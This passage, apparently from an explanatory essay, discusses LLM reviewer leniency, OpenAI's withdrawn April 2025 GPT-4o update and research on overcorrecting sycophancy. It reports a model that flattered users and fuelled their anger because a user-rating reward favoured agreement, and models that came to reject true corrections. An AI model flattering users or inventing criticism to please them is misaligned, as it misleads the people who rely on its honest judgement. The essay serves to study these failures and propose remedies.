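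The leniency varies by paper and by model. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found less inflation for papers that people had rated highly. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), which compared reviews of 300 ICLR submissions, Gemini was generally more favourable than human reviewers. The OpenAI and Claude models were close to the human reviewers on rejected papers and posters, and harsher on papers chosen for talks. The models also used a narrower range of scores. A reviewer who gives nearly every paper a middling score will overrate weak papers and underrate strong ones, even if they have no particular attitude to criticism.

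A reviewer can also give a generous score alongside a long list of complaints. All the models in the first of these studies wrote much longer reviews than people did, and the models in the ICLR comparison complained more often than people about missing comparisons with earlier methods. A reviewer could make that complaint about almost any machine learning paper. The scores don't show whether such complaints were fair, so they are better evidence that the models aren't generally harsh than that they don't manufacture criticism.

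### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of a deployed assistant went in the opposite direction, toward sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and started withdrawing it four days later. The update's training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

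The updated model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

Users who rate answers to their own questions are recipients, and their feedback evidently favoured agreement, as it did in experiments with approving and disapproving chatbots. But the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and it wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

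OpenAI also reports that the model tended to fuel users' anger. It might therefore have harshly criticized a colleague's report to please a furious user, much as other models were more critical of texts that users said they disliked.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training and system prompts (standing instructions) to steer the model away from sycophancy. Experiments on smaller models suggest that such corrections can go too far.

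### Overcorrection

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model giving up a correct answer because the user objects and correcting a wrong one because it has seen evidence. The researchers trained four small models to keep correct answers under pressure and measured how this changed both tendencies.

After training to resist pressure, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 33 percentage points less often on a fact-checking dataset, but it also corrected wrong answers 54 points less often when shown evidence. Three of the four models became more resistant to pressure on all four datasets, and each of the three became worse at using evidence on three datasets, in some cases only slightly. Training the models to resist pressure and accept evidence at the same time reduced this problem but didn't remove it. The two tendencies seem to depend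 on many of the same model components, which may be why it is hard to change one without the other.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested 1,000 cases in which a model first answered incorrectly and a hesitant user then suggested the right answer. It concludes that training models to be sceptical of users can make them reject true information. Models trained with the paper's own method, which teaches them to reason about the user's claim, accepted 65% to 80% of the corrections.

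Ma and colleagues built the training data from the models' own answers, and no person compared the results, so raters who admire critics can't have caused the change they measured. The models also became resistant to correction rather than critical. A model that refuses to accept a correction might still review an essay fairly, and neither experiment tested that.

### Isolating the raters' part

False criticism can thus come from a bonus for the number of complaints, a prompt, unbalanced data or synthetic disagreement. To test whether admiration for critics is also a cause, researchers would have to exclude all of these. They could ask a model a neutral question, such as what it thinks of an essay, have onlookers choose between its reviews, and train it only on those choices. If the model then invented more faults in essays known to be sound, the onlookers' choices would be the cause.

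But the raters might have chosen those reviews because they believed the complaints, without forming any opinion of the reviewer. To help separate belief from admiration, researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the raters that one model wrote both reviews, and the other half that two different models did. A false complaint is equally believable in both cases, but only raters in the second group can conclude that one reviewer is more intelligent than the other. If the second group prefers unfounded criticism more strongly, and a model trained on its choices invents more faults, admiration is the likely cause.

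The instruction may not fully remove the impression, since a rater could still think that one of a model's answers was cleverer than another. But if it works, it would be easy to use, because the two answers in a comparison often come from the same model and a developer would only have to tell the raters so.

### Remedies

Checking criticism against the facts helps regardless of what causes the errors. Jin and Chen propose a filter for code reviews that runs both the original code and the model's suggested fix against tests. If the original passes, the complaint was probably false. Essays have no such tests, but researchers can insert known flaws into them, as OpenAI's contractors did with code. They can also require a reviewer to quote the passage it objects to, which would make it easier to notice when a footnote answers the objection.

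A critic trained only on flawed work may learn to expect a flaw in everything. Most of CriticGPT's training data contained inserted bugs, and critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters agreed less often when they had no known bug to refer to. However, unmodified code can still contain bugs. A developer could give raters essays that experts have already checked, and tell them which ones are sound.

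*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* balanced right and wrong users in its training data. A developer could likewise train a critic on equal numbers of sound and flawed essays, such as the two copies of the bus essay. But probably fewer than half of the essays students submit are flawless, so a critic trained this way might be too lenient in use.

Hiding whether a reviewer praised or criticized the work would more directly prevent raters from admiring or disliking the reviewer for being harsh. A developer could turn each reviewer's claims into neutral questions, such as "Does the essay account for the cost of extra drivers?", and have raters answer them with the essay in front of them. A program would then credit whichever review matched the answer. Raters could also say how much each point matters, so that a reviewer couldn't score well by listing true but trivial faults.

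Nobody seems to have tried this with AI feedback. It would cost more than asking raters which review is better. For judgements with no neutral fact to check, such as whether an essay is dull, raters would still have to rely on the review itself.
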